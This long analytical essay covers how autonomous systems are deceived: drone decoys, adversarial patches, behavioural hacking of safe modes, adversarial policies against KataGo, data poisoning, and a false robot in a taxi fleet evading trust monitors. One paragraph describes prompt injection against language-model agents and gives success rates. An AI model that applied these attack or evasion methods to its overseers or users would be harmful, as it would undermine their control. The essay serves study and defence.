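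The imitation can be crude in every other respect because radar measures so little. Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, said in ABC News' *Operation False Target* that an incoming drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude. So his forces try to jam or shoot down all of them. Ihnat later warned in *Enemy uses 60% Shaheds and 40% decoy drones in attacks* that Gerbera-type drones can also carry explosives. Ignoring a drone is therefore dangerous even after identifying its model correctly.

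Some decoys consist only of a signal. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, so a jammer that records a pulse and replays it 10 microseconds late creates a false target 1.5 km farther away. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, pointed out that this false echo need not be stronger than the real target's, provided it passes the radar's detection threshold. They also noted that, besides overloading a defence, decoys can draw fire away from a particular aircraft or provoke a hidden radar into revealing itself.

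Estimates of the share of Russian drones that are decoys vary. Euronews (2024) put it at more than half, and at up to 75% of new production at one factory, citing an anonymous person familiar with the production. Later counts are lower. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 drones that month, including 3,065 strike drones, which leaves about 40% as decoys. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, used Ukrainian air force reports and gave 38% for the same month and total. Radar does not distinguish decoys from strike drones in flight, so these shares probably depend partly on wreckage and later analysis.

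Russia has since turned to faster drones. According to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*, Russia launched more than 1,900 drones on 22–28 November 2026, including 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds. At most about 41% could have been decoys, and fewer if the other drones included conventional Shaheds. Ukraine stopped 77.4% of the jets and 91% of the others. A slow decoy cannot pass for a jet, so speed has become useful for recognition. The overall interception rate of about 83% is harder to interpret because it includes interceptions of drones that carried no warhead.

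### What a decoy costs each side

Maurin wrote that Russia's decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. At $10,000 each, 50 decoys cost $500,000. A defender who fires one $500,000 missile at each decoy spends $25 million, 50 times what the decoys cost. But Ukraine also builds small interceptor drones, and Maurin gave the price of one, the Sting, as $2,500. Fifty of them cost $125,000, a quarter of what the decoys cost.

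This reversal depends on the price of the decoy. According to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, a Gerbera costs $2,000–3,000, compared with $50,000–70,000 for an armed Shahed-136. Fifty Gerberas would then cost $100,000–150,000, and the two sides would spend about the same. The calculation also assumes that every interceptor hits. If half miss, the defender needs two per decoy on average and spends $250,000.

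Cheap interceptors also reduce the need for recognition. Let p be the probability that a drone is armed, D the average damage an armed drone would do if it got through, and C the cost of stopping it. In money alone, shooting is worthwhile if

p × D > C

Suppose D is $500,000. Under this rule, firing a $500,000 missile breaks even if the drone is certain to be armed and loses money otherwise. A $2,500 interceptor is worth using if more than 1 drone in 200 is armed. Few defenders would apply the rule literally, because armed drones also kill people, but it helps explain why a defence with cheap interceptors can afford to treat every drone as real.

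The number of shots available may matter more than their price. Suppose a city's defenders have 60 shots for one night and every shot hits. If Russia sends 60 armed drones, none gets through. If it adds 40 decoys that the defenders cannot tell apart from the armed drones, the 60 shots will hit 36 armed drones and 24 decoys on average, and the other 24 armed drones will get through. At Frontliner's prices, the 40 decoys cost $80,000–120,000. Sending 24 more armed drones instead would also saturate the defence and let 24 through, but it would cost $1.2–1.7 million.

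### False alarms when the opponent supplies them

A defender who cannot afford to engage everything must separate real targets from false ones, and a recognition system's advertised accuracy says little about how well it will do this against decoys. Suppose that a system surveys 10 real targets and 90 other objects, and detects 95% of the real ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

Share real = (detection rate × real targets) / (detection rate × real targets + false-alarm rate × other objects)

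If the other objects are ordinary clutter, such as farm machinery, perhaps 5% will pass as targets. If an opponent has built them to pass, the rate might be 60%.

| | Ordinary clutter | Decoys built to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets that raise an alarm | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False ones that raise an alarm | 4.5 | 54 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 68% | 15% |

The detection rate is the same in both columns, so a test that measured only detection would not reveal the problem. An analyst who trusted the system in the first case would be wrong roughly five times in six in the second, and would have about 64 alarms to check instead of 14.

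Raising the threshold helps only partly. With 10 real targets and 90 decoys, a stricter setting that detects 70% of the targets and mistakes 20% of the decoys for targets will produce 7 real alarms and 18 false ones. The share of alarms that are real rises to 28%, but the system now misses 3 of the 10 targets.

The 60% pass rate is an assumption, and there is little public evidence of the real rate against automated systems in war. Maurin argued that military deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, but he said he was proposing the effect on automated classifiers and had not observed it. He did observe people react to deception at Pokrovsk in January 2025, when he pretended over the radio to be calling from a trench whose status was unknown. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming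 out of a bunker there to check. Maurin has a commercial interest in the argument because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys.

He acknowledged the main objection, that a new decoy may work at first but a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as false. He suggested that even an unsuccessful decoy might use up analysts' attention or computing capacity, and he called this a hypothesis too. The evidence that decoys deplete air defences is much stronger than the evidence that they confuse trained classifiers, because the Ukrainian defenders were often not classifying the drones at all.

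### Adversarial examples

An opponent can look for weaknesses in a trained model more systematically. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that the model misreads it. In the best-known digital version, the attacker calculates for each pixel whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the model's error, and then shifts every pixel a little in the harmful direction:

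Altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the image)

Here ε is the size of the shift, and the gradient measures how much the error changes when each pixel changes. A person may not notice the shifts because each one is small, but thousands of them in the right directions can change the model's answer. Similar searches have found ways to beat strong game-playing programs.

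A digital attacker needs access to the image after the camera has recorded it. An opponent who has broken that far into a military network could usually do something more destructive. A physical attacker changes the object itself, for instance with a printed sticker called an adversarial patch. The pattern must still work after printing, in changing light, and from different angles and distances. Researchers showed that this is possible by 3D-printing a turtle with a pattern that made a vision model label it a rifle.

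### How useful such attacks are in war

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examines whether an enemy could use these methods to hide something valuable from American surveillance. In the study's scenario, software searches camera and radar images and intercepted communications, and people review whatever it finds.

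They first measured how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple neural network to sort small pictures into ten categories, which it did with 73% accuracy, and attacked it digitally with different amounts of information about it. An attacker without the original model trained a substitute and altered the pictures to fool the substitute.

| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy under attack |
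|---|---|
| Neither its design nor its training data | 18% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design and training data | 10% |
| Every parameter | 8% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so even the least informed attacker made the model nearly useless. This result probably overstates the attacker's ability, because the substitute model learned from pictures very similar to the original ones. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the attacker's training pictures, the model's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. Keeping details of the model secret gave little protection in this experiment, but they still recommended secrecy because each missing piece of information makes the attacker's work harder.

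In the physical test, the team drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They designed patches with full knowledge of the three detection models and put them on the Jeep and along its route. The patches cut detection to nearly zero in digital versions of the attack, but in the real footage they disrupted the models only at low altitude, where a model might mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared.

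Viewing geometry favours the recognition system over an adversarial patch. For the same camera, a patch must grow in proportion to distance to cover the same number of pixels, so one that works from 100 feet would have to be 250 times as wide to work from 25,000 feet. Zhang and colleagues estimated that useful patches might have to be at least the size of football fields, which is too large for anything that moves. Whoever places the patch also cannot choose the camera's angle or zoom.

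They added that even a patch that worked 99% of the time would leave a moving vehicle exposed. At 30 frames a second, the model would detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to build a track. But this calculation assumes errors in successive frames are independent. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so a patch that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

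The test was also limited because none of the three models had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert, and one often called the vehicle a building even without a patch. The conclusion also concerns surveillance from a distance. A hovering drone or ground robot that works within 100 feet of its target would be more vulnerable to such patterns. An attack drone flying at 30 m/s covers that distance in about one second and has normally chosen its target by then.

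Cheaper methods did as well or better against the other sensors. For radar, the team simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes that appear as bright spots in radar images. Placing one on each vehicle cut a detector's average precision, a combined measure of how well it finds and identifies objects, from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector restored it to 56%. Larger reflectors might cover a vehicle completely, but bright spots also draw attention to where the enemy is trying to hide something.

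One test on intercepted speech compared a mathematically optimised alteration with simple changes to the recording. The software identified the right speaker 82% of the time on the original clips. Accuracy fell to 70% with the optimised alteration, 56% with added static and 32% with a lower sampling rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the optimised method, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software. The method also failed when sent over a real radio, although other researchers had by then reported speech attacks that worked through the air in quiet laboratories.

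Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, because ordinary deception is often cheaper, more practical and more effective. They deliberately left decoys for later work, so their conclusion does not apply to an opponent who wants to cause false alarms.

### Simple disguises against trained models

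Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which ordinary deception defeated a detection system. Engineers spent six days training the system on Marines who walked around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and walked disguised as the tree.

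None of them needed to know the model's parameters. The system had learned to detect people walking upright because its training included nothing else. A person watching would have noticed a moving cardboard box immediately. This was a single informal trial of a system with a week's training, so the 100% success rate is weak evidence of how a mature product would perform.

Russia has tried similar tricks on equipment. In 2023, photographs showed car tyres on the wings of parked Russian aircraft. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on top. In June 2026, Russian trucks began to appear with bold black-and-white stripes as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply roads.

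Todd Humphreys, one of the researchers behind the drone and yacht spoofing experiments, told RFE/RL that the striped paint may be more effective than many people realise. A striped truck no longer resembles the images the classifier was trained on. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, said designers cannot simply loosen the classifier's criteria, because a model that recognises military buses should not label school buses as military too.

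Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) pointed out that the paint makes a truck more conspicuous to a human pilot and does nothing against a thermal camera. The operator of Ukraine's American-made Hornet drone reportedly selects an object that software may have flagged. The stripes might keep the software from flagging a truck, but they would help an operator watching the video to spot it. Neither publication gives a measured success rate, so the trucks are stronger evidence that Russian units expect the paint to help than that it does.

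Experience with dazzle paint on ships suggests that the effect of camouflage may be hard to establish even after it has been used. The British Admiralty's 1918 analysis found that submarines attacked painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and unpainted ships on 1.12%. But of the ships hit by torpedoes, 43% of the painted ones sank, against 54% of the unpainted ones. The paint could explain these differences, but so could the types of ships and the routes they sailed. An American count of 78 unpainted merchant ships sunk and only 18 painted ones means little without the number of each at sea.

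Better-controlled physical tests exist for civilian cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2025) tested published attacks against the sign-reading systems of commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of one system, but success across systems was much lower than earlier research had suggested. This is probably partly because many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a system must fool it throughout the approach, while one who wants it to detect a false sign may need to fool it only briefly.

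### Checking with several sensors

A disguise that fools a camera often fails against radar or a thermal sensor, so combining different sensors is a natural defence. How well it works depends on the rule for combining their reports. Suppose three different sensors view an object, and an opponent can fool each one 20% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of hiding a real target | Chance that a decoy passes |
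|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports a target | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| At least two report it | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three report it | 48.8% | 0.8% |

A recognition rule that makes targets harder to hide also makes decoys easier to use, and vice versa. Which rule is better depends on whether a missed target or a false alarm does more harm. An opponent who learns the rule can choose the type of deception it handles worst.

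Sensors may not fail independently, as Zhang and colleagues illustrated with a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and laser sensor struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each change erased the history of her movement, so the software never had enough of it to predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody was attacking the car, but the case shows that several sensors can have trouble with the same unusual object, and a majority vote among them would then fail too. Zhang and colleagues recommended that software keep tracking an object even when its label changes.

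Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, were more doubtful about combining sensors. Each extra sensor complicates the opponent's task but is also another input to manipulate, and the number of possible deceptions grows faster than the number of valid inputs. They considered it an open question whether combining sensors makes a system more robust overall.

Separate machines may also classify the same target differently. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which two loitering munitions from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle under jamming. One identifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. The scenario shows a real gap in the design, because more data will not resolve the conflict unless someone has decided in advance what the machines should do when their classifications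 differ.

The lens in Russia's decoys imitates a Shahed only on radar, so additional sensors could help tell them apart. The analyst Samuel Bendett told CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, that artificial intelligence might eventually distinguish decoys from real Shaheds by size, motor sound and flight pattern. Russia could respond by copying the sound and shape, but each addition would make the decoy more expensive and reduce the cost advantage that makes it worth sending.

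### Retraining and adversarial training

Defenders usually counter a disguise by adding examples of it to the training data. Zhang and colleagues estimated that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, distributing new software takes hours, and training people takes weeks. The time it takes to notice the attack is much less predictable. Decoys are easier to notice because the defender recovers them, while a hidden target produces no example to learn from.

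An opponent can respond to retraining by changing the pattern again. Humphreys expected that a classifier would need thousands of images of striped trucks, after which the Russians could change the pattern. RFE/RL had already seen a truck with swirls instead of stripes. Repainting a truck is probably cheaper than collecting and labelling thousands of images, although every drone in the fleet can use the same retrained model. Retraining also fails when the sensor records the same data for a decoy and a real target. If a radar measures only speed, direction and altitude, and the decoy matches an armed drone on all three, training on that radar's data cannot separate them.

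Adversarial training tries to prepare for disguises before an opponent uses them. At each step, the training software searches for the permitted alteration that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the model to reduce that error:

Choose the model that minimises the average over examples of [the maximum, over permitted alterations, of the error]

As with the formula for contested risk, the result is only as good as the list of permitted alterations. A model hardened against small changes in pixel brightness has not been trained to handle a disguise such as a cardboard box. Jatho and Kroll noted that even models that match or exceed people on one kind of image distortion are no better at handling other kinds as a result. The search also slows training, and hardened models usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images.

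Zhang and colleagues found similar drawbacks in two other defences. Splitting the training data among three models would let a defender discard one that an enemy had stolen, but each model was only 10–12% accurate under attack by an uninformed opponent, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels before recognition made the attacks much less effective, but it reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

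Human review protects better against decoys than against concealment. An analyst who checks every alarm may recognise a decoy, if there is time and the machine's label does not sway the decision. Jatho and Kroll asked whether an operator under fire would question the system, knowing that it is right 98% of the time in tests and a trained person only 88%. An analyst who sees only the alarms never sees a target that the software missed. Spot checks of rejected images can help, but they are unlikely to catch a target that appears in only a few. If analysts check a random 1% of all rejected images, and a person could recognise a hidden vehicle in 100 of the rejected images, the chance that they see at least one of those 100 is about 63%. If the vehicle is recognisable in only one image, the chance is 1%.

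## Exploiting predictable behaviour, safe modes and software

An opponent can defeat an autonomous system by learning what it does in a certain situation and then creating that situation, without disguising anything. In CNAS's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2016), Paul Scharre called this behavioural hacking, or "exploiting predictable behaviors". He listed it separately from spoofing and from ordinary hacking (breaking into a system's software).

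Suppose a drone flies home whenever it loses its control link. An opponent could spoof it by transmitting false satellite signals so that it misjudges where home is, or hack its software and change the stored coordinates of the base. The opponent could also jam the link whenever the drone approaches something he wants to protect. The drone would then fly away because it had correctly detected the lost link and followed its rule.

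The difference matters mainly for defence. Authenticated signals help against spoofing and cryptographic signatures on software help against tampering, but neither helps when the signals are genuine and the software is intact.

Some cases are hard to classify. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), treated spoofing and behavioural hacking together, as ways of triggering an unwanted reaction. He imagined Hamas placing a targeting radar on top of a school to draw a strike by the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radar emissions and dives onto their source. Leys called this spoofing, but the radar is real and the Harpy would identify it correctly. More accurate radar recognition would not prevent the strike, because the weakness is the rule that an active radar is reason enough to attack.

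American officials have discussed using such methods themselves. Breaking Defense (2019) quoted an official from the Pentagon's Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Organization as saying, "We are attacking the autonomy, not just the platform." The article suggested using hacking, jamming and deception against Russia's Uran-9, an armed ground robot, before it came close enough to shoot at. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, warned more generally that opponents will manipulate the behaviour of autonomous military systems. Both sources describe intentions or expectations, and neither gives a success rate.

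### Why operators want predictability

The Defense Science Board wanted people and other machines to be able to anticipate what an autonomous system will do. People can't supervise a machine well, or work safely beside it, if they can never predict its next move. But CNAS pointed out that a predictable system is open to behavioural hacking. Its example was a London trader whom American prosecutors indicted in 2015 for market manipulation connected with the 2010 flash crash, whose causes remain disputed.

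Making a drone predictable to its operator need not make it much easier to exploit, because operators and opponents mostly need to predict different things. An operator needs to know that the drone will stay inside its assigned area and stop when told to. An opponent gains more from knowing which route it will take home. Designers can therefore fix the limits on the drone's behaviour and vary its choices within them. If it picks at random among four equally good routes, an opponent who can watch only one will meet it 25% of the time instead of every time. The operator can still know the route in advance if the drone takes its choices from a secret list that the operator also has.

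Random choice does little good if all the options have the same weakness. If a vehicle picks at random among four routes to one landing site, an opponent can still wait at the site.

Complexity doesn't reliably protect a system either, because an opponent with a copy can still find its weak points by trial and error. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

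In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures enemy stones by surrounding them and wins by controlling more of the board. By 2022, the freely available program KataGo was far stronger than the best human players. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. More search normally makes KataGo stronger.

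KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses. When looking ahead, the adversary could use KataGo's own network to predict its replies. It trained against weaker versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it improved.

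The finished adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although an amateur could beat it. It won mainly by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe even while the adversary was surrounding it, and by the time the search found the danger, KataGo could no longer save the stones. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won about 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than in normal play.

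Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, learned the method from the adversarial program's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. An opponent may therefore be able to exploit a weakness with almost no computing, even if finding it took a great deal.

Without further training, the adversary also won about 6% of games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Those rates are remarkable for such a poor player, though far below the 97% it achieved against the program it was trained to beat. Human experts did much better against other programs because they understood the idea and could adjust it. This suggests that keeping a system out of an opponent's hands gives some protection against an attack tuned automatically to a different system, but less against a person who understands the underlying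 weakness.

KataGo almost never met its weak positions by chance against ordinary players, but the adversary brought them about in nearly every game. However, the team had unlimited practice, an exact copy of the target, and a game in which both players see the whole board and the same moves always produce the same position. An opponent facing a drone in bad weather has none of these advantages, so the 97% success rate is weak evidence of how often a similar attack would succeed in war.

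### Attempts to repair the weakness

Wang and colleagues found that the central weakness remained even in versions of KataGo that had been through training against the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined the problem of repair more thoroughly. They tested three defences:

| Defence | Idea behind it |
|---|---|
| Training on prepared positions | KataGo practises positions that contain the dangerous rings |
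| Repeated adversarial training | Attacker and defender take turns training against each other over many rounds |
| A different kind of network | A vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly, replaces the usual design |

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but all three failed when the researchers trained new adversaries against each defended program. The new adversaries won roughly 90% of games against the program trained on prepared positions and about 80% against each of the other two. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring.

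The defenders had learned to handle particular ring positions, but the attackers found others that worked. A tester who had tried only the original attack might have declared the first program repaired. The striped trucks posed the same difficulty for image classifiers, but here the defenders had an enormous supply of perfectly labelled training games.

Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system. The rules never change, the programs play far better than people on average, and the defenders knew what kind of attack to expect. The defences still failed, which is fairly strong evidence that high ordinary performance does not make a system robust. It is weaker evidence that robustness is unattainable, since the researchers tried three defences with limited computing power on programs from 2022 to 2024, and a later program might have overcome the weakness.

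### Safe modes as openings

A safe mode is one that a machine enters when something goes wrong, as when a drone follows its rule for a lost link. The Defense Science Board named fail-safe and return-to-base modes among the design requirements that an opponent might exploit, and Iran's disputed account of capturing the RQ-170 describes a similar exploit. These modes are attractive targets because they are easy to trigger. Designers make them that way because a machine that stops only when it is certain of danger will sometimes stop too late.

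Suppose drones return to base whenever they lose their link, and this happens on 1% of ordinary missions. The rule ends 10 missions in 1,000 and saves some aircraft, which is probably worthwhile. If an opponent can break the link on 60% of missions, the same rule ends 600 in 1,000. It may still save the aircraft, but the opponent has stopped most of the missions without shooting at anything.

An opponent who watches several drones return home may also work out where their base is, or wait along the route.

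Driverless taxis are the clearest civilian example. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo taxis to protest against the service's expansion. The cars stopped and generally stayed where they were until somebody removed the cone. The activists had not tampered with the software or sent a false signal. Stopping was sensible, since an object on the bonnet may block a sensor or mean that the car has hit something, but a human driver would then have got out and removed the cone.

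The protest was not a controlled trial, so it gives no reliable success rate, but simple arithmetic shows what determines the damage. On average,

Cars out of service = cars stopped per hour × hours that each one stays stopped

If activists stop 12 taxis an hour and each waits 30 minutes for help, six taxis will be out of service at any time. If help comes in five minutes, the figure falls to one. A company can therefore reduce the harm by sending staff faster, even if it can't tell a prank from a real obstruction. This calculation leaves out the harm to other people, which could range from a nuisance if a taxi stops in a side street to deaths if it stops in front of a fire station.

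The Defense Science Board noted that designers may let a machine take over from its operator to protect people or equipment, or when instructions are contradictory. An opponent who can create an apparent emergency, or insert a command that conflicts with the operator's, might therefore cause the machine to take over even though the control link still works.

Removing safe modes would usually be a mistake. A driverless taxi that drove on with something on its bonnet could kill somebody, and a drone with no rule for a lost link would be dangerous as soon as its radio broke. Any default action will help some opponents, so designers have to consider the likely opponent and the possible harm when choosing one.

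### Mis-training a system that learns

Some systems continue to learn after they enter service, adjusting their estimates of how likely events are and how much each outcome matters. The Defense Science Board warned that an opponent could therefore "mis-train" them by staging misleading circumstances.

Consider a harbour defence system that estimates whether an approaching boat is hostile. Of the first 100 boats that came close, 10 were hostile, so the system starts from a probability of 10%. Its sensors then pick up behaviour that is 20 times as likely from a hostile boat as from a harmless one. By Bayes' rule,

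Probability hostile = (0.10 × 20) / (0.10 × 20 + 0.90) = 69%

If the alarm threshold is 50%, the system raises the alarm. Now suppose that the opponent first sends 900 harmless boats. The system has seen 10 hostile boats in 1,000, so its starting probability is 1%. The same suspicious behaviour now produces

Probability hostile = (0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) = 17%

The system stays silent. Its observations were accurate and its calculation was correct, but it wrongly assumed that the boats it had seen, most of which the opponent had chosen, were a fair sample of the boats to come.

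Designers could set a 5% minimum for the starting probability, which would bring the final figure to about 51%, just enough to trigger the alarm. This would cause more false alarms in a harbour that really has become safer. They could also stop the system from learning in service and update it only after people have checked the new data. That would prevent an opponent from using this method, but the system would adapt slowly to changes in the opponent's tactics.

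People can be deceived in the same way. Egypt's repeated military exercises near the Suez Canal helped lead Israeli analysts to discount the preparations for the October 1973 attack. An automated system may be easier to mislead this way if every copy shares what it learns, because the opponent then has to stage the events in only one place.

In the best-known public case, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had coordinated to make it post racist messages. Some of those messages simply repeated what users had typed, so the case only partly involved learning. It shows how quickly a group can find and exploit a system's responses when anyone can interact with it.

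An opponent can also use data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples in the data that engineers use to train a system, perhaps before it enters service. CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* argued that an attacker may break into a network during development because reliably deceiving a learning system requires knowledge of a specific flaw, and an attacker with enough access could either discover one or create one. CSET was writing about software that defends computer networks, but the reasoning also applies to a target recognition model if its developers keep the training data on a network that outsiders can reach.

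### What an attacker wants from the software

Security specialists sort attacks on software by whether the attacker wants to steal information, change it, or stop the system from working. These attacks target confidentiality, integrity and availability respectively.

A breach of confidentiality could expose the orders, rules for using force and target descriptions that an autonomous weapon may hold. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iraqi militants had used software that cost about $26 to intercept unencrypted video from American Predator drones. They could see some of what the operators saw, but they did not gain control of the drones.

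The Defense Science Board regarded confidentiality as a lesser concern for autonomous systems than the other two, which may underrate it. With a stolen copy of the software, an opponent can practise against the real target without limit, as the Go researchers did. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. In the image experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker with no inside knowledge did nearly as well as one with full knowledge, whereas the Go adversary lost most of its strength against programs it had not trained on. Secrecy probably helps more against attacks that depend on a long series of exact responses than against attacks that can be developed on a substitute model that makes similar mistakes.

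A breach of integrity changes what the system does. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, altered the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. A similar attack on a weapon could change its target list or make it falsely report that all is well. Integrity attacks are especially dangerous in autonomous systems because there is no person handling the intermediate steps who might notice something wrong.

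A loss of availability means the system doesn't work when its owner needs it. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack on the Viasat satellite network disabled thousands of modems. In Germany it also cut off remote supervision of about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating power automatically. This was harmless for turbines, but an armed machine that kept running after its supervisors lost contact would be a much more serious problem.

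An attacker can get into an autonomous system at many points. The Defense Science Board mentioned brief access at any stage "from the drawing board to the battlefield", remote access through a network, and entry through the sensors. Updates sent by radio are another route. Even small risks add up along a supply chain. If each of 10 suppliers has an independent 2% chance of delivering compromised software, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Every machine that uses that software may then have the same hidden flaw.

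In 2016 the Board expected military systems to be easier to protect than office networks, because the Department of Defense would control more of their software. That seems less likely to hold for the cheap drones that now dominate the fighting in Ukraine, since many of their parts are commercial.

The Board described a defence in which a machine tests each incoming command in an onboard simulation and refuses it if the predicted result breaks a rule. This could catch an order to fly into a hillside, but not a harmful command that stays within the rules, and an attacker who can alter the software may also be able to alter the simulator. CNAS observed that people have a natural advantage here. A soldier who receives a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably suspect a ruse, and one who is given his own base as a target will assume an error. A machine will not detect such problems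 unless its designers have anticipated them.

Software agents that read emails, web pages and documents are vulnerable to prompt injection, which falls somewhere between feeding a system false data and compromising its software. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so hostile text in a document can redirect it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, reported that a single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time in one set of tests. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in about a third of cases, and at least one of a hundred in about 63%. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of a hundred would almost always succeed, so the model evidently resisted some of the attacks consistently. These rates apply to one model and one collection of attacks, and such figures go out of date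 quickly. Even so, a low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can easily try again.

### One false robot in a fleet

Machines that work as a team depend on one another's reports, which gives an opponent another way to attack them. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) simulated a fleet of driverless taxis in San Francisco's financial district, on a map with 1,026 intersections. Real taxi records determined how often requests arrived and where. Each run covered two days, and the researchers averaged their results over 100 runs.

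A central server assigned passengers to taxis each minute. For a given taxi and passenger, it calculated

Cost = travel time from the taxi's reported position to the pickup point + travel time of the trip

The server chose the set of assignments with the lowest total cost, and it could reassign a passenger until a taxi arrived. A passenger's trip takes the same time in any taxi, so the assignments depended largely on the taxis' reported positions.

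The false taxi exploited this rule by looking for a passenger whom an honest taxi was about to reach and reporting that it was already at the pickup point. The server then tended to give the false taxi the job, and the honest taxi turned away. The false taxi never picked anyone up. By the time the server reassigned the passenger, the honest taxi might be far away, and passengers who waited too long cancelled.

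One such taxi was enough to destabilise a fleet of 35 honest ones that was stable without it. The false taxi was added to the 35, so the fleet lost no real capacity, and all the damage came from sending honest taxis to the wrong places. The effect also appeared when the false taxi could exaggerate its position only within a limit, if that limit was large enough.

"Destabilise" has a milder technical meaning here than in ordinary use. At each moment, the researchers added the number of passengers waiting to all the cancellations so far, and they called the system stable if the long-run average of this total stayed finite. Because past cancellations stay in the total, a false taxi that caused one extra cancellation an hour for ever would make the average grow without limit. The fleet would then count as unstable even if it served nearly everyone else. The result therefore shows that one false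 taxi can cause lasting harm, but not that it can halt the service. The simulated attacker also knew every honest taxi's position and every outstanding request, which a real attacker might not.

The researchers tried a more sophisticated planner that simulated the next 10 minutes or more under many possible patterns of demand before choosing an assignment. This kind of planning should improve on the simple rule when all the taxis are honest, but it could do worse when the fleet contained undetected false taxis, because its plans included pickups that never happened.

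Francos and colleagues used two tests to find false taxis. The first checked whether a taxi's reported position looked reliable, using a model based on real recordings of GPS spoofing. The second checked whether the taxi did its work, giving it a good mark for each pickup and bad marks for passengers it failed to collect. The server permanently removed any taxi that did badly enough on either test. In the simulations, using both tests worked better than using either alone, and the backlog of passengers shrank again after the false taxis had gone.

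The monitor needs time, however. The position test averaged 67 minutes of data before it produced a result. Under the study's settings, a taxi that never collected anyone needed 32 bad marks before the work test could remove it, although one lost passenger could add two. The same settings imply that a taxi with more than about one good mark in ten would pass the work test in the long run. A false taxi could therefore stay in the fleet by doing a little honest work, if it also kept its false positions close to the true ones. The position test also needs a trusted reference to compare with the reported position, and a real fleet under attack may not have one.

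In *DASH*, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) proposed detecting compromised team members with bait tasks to which the command centre already knows the answer. Their simulated surveillance team consisted of ground vehicles, an AI agent and a human analyst. The centre planted objects for the vehicles to find and gave the AI agent and the analyst test items. After a failure, a vehicle had its software reinstalled, the AI agent was retrained, and a standby replaced the analyst. The paper's summary says that the team succeeded in about 80% of its missions under heavy attack, but its list of contributions gives 60%, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

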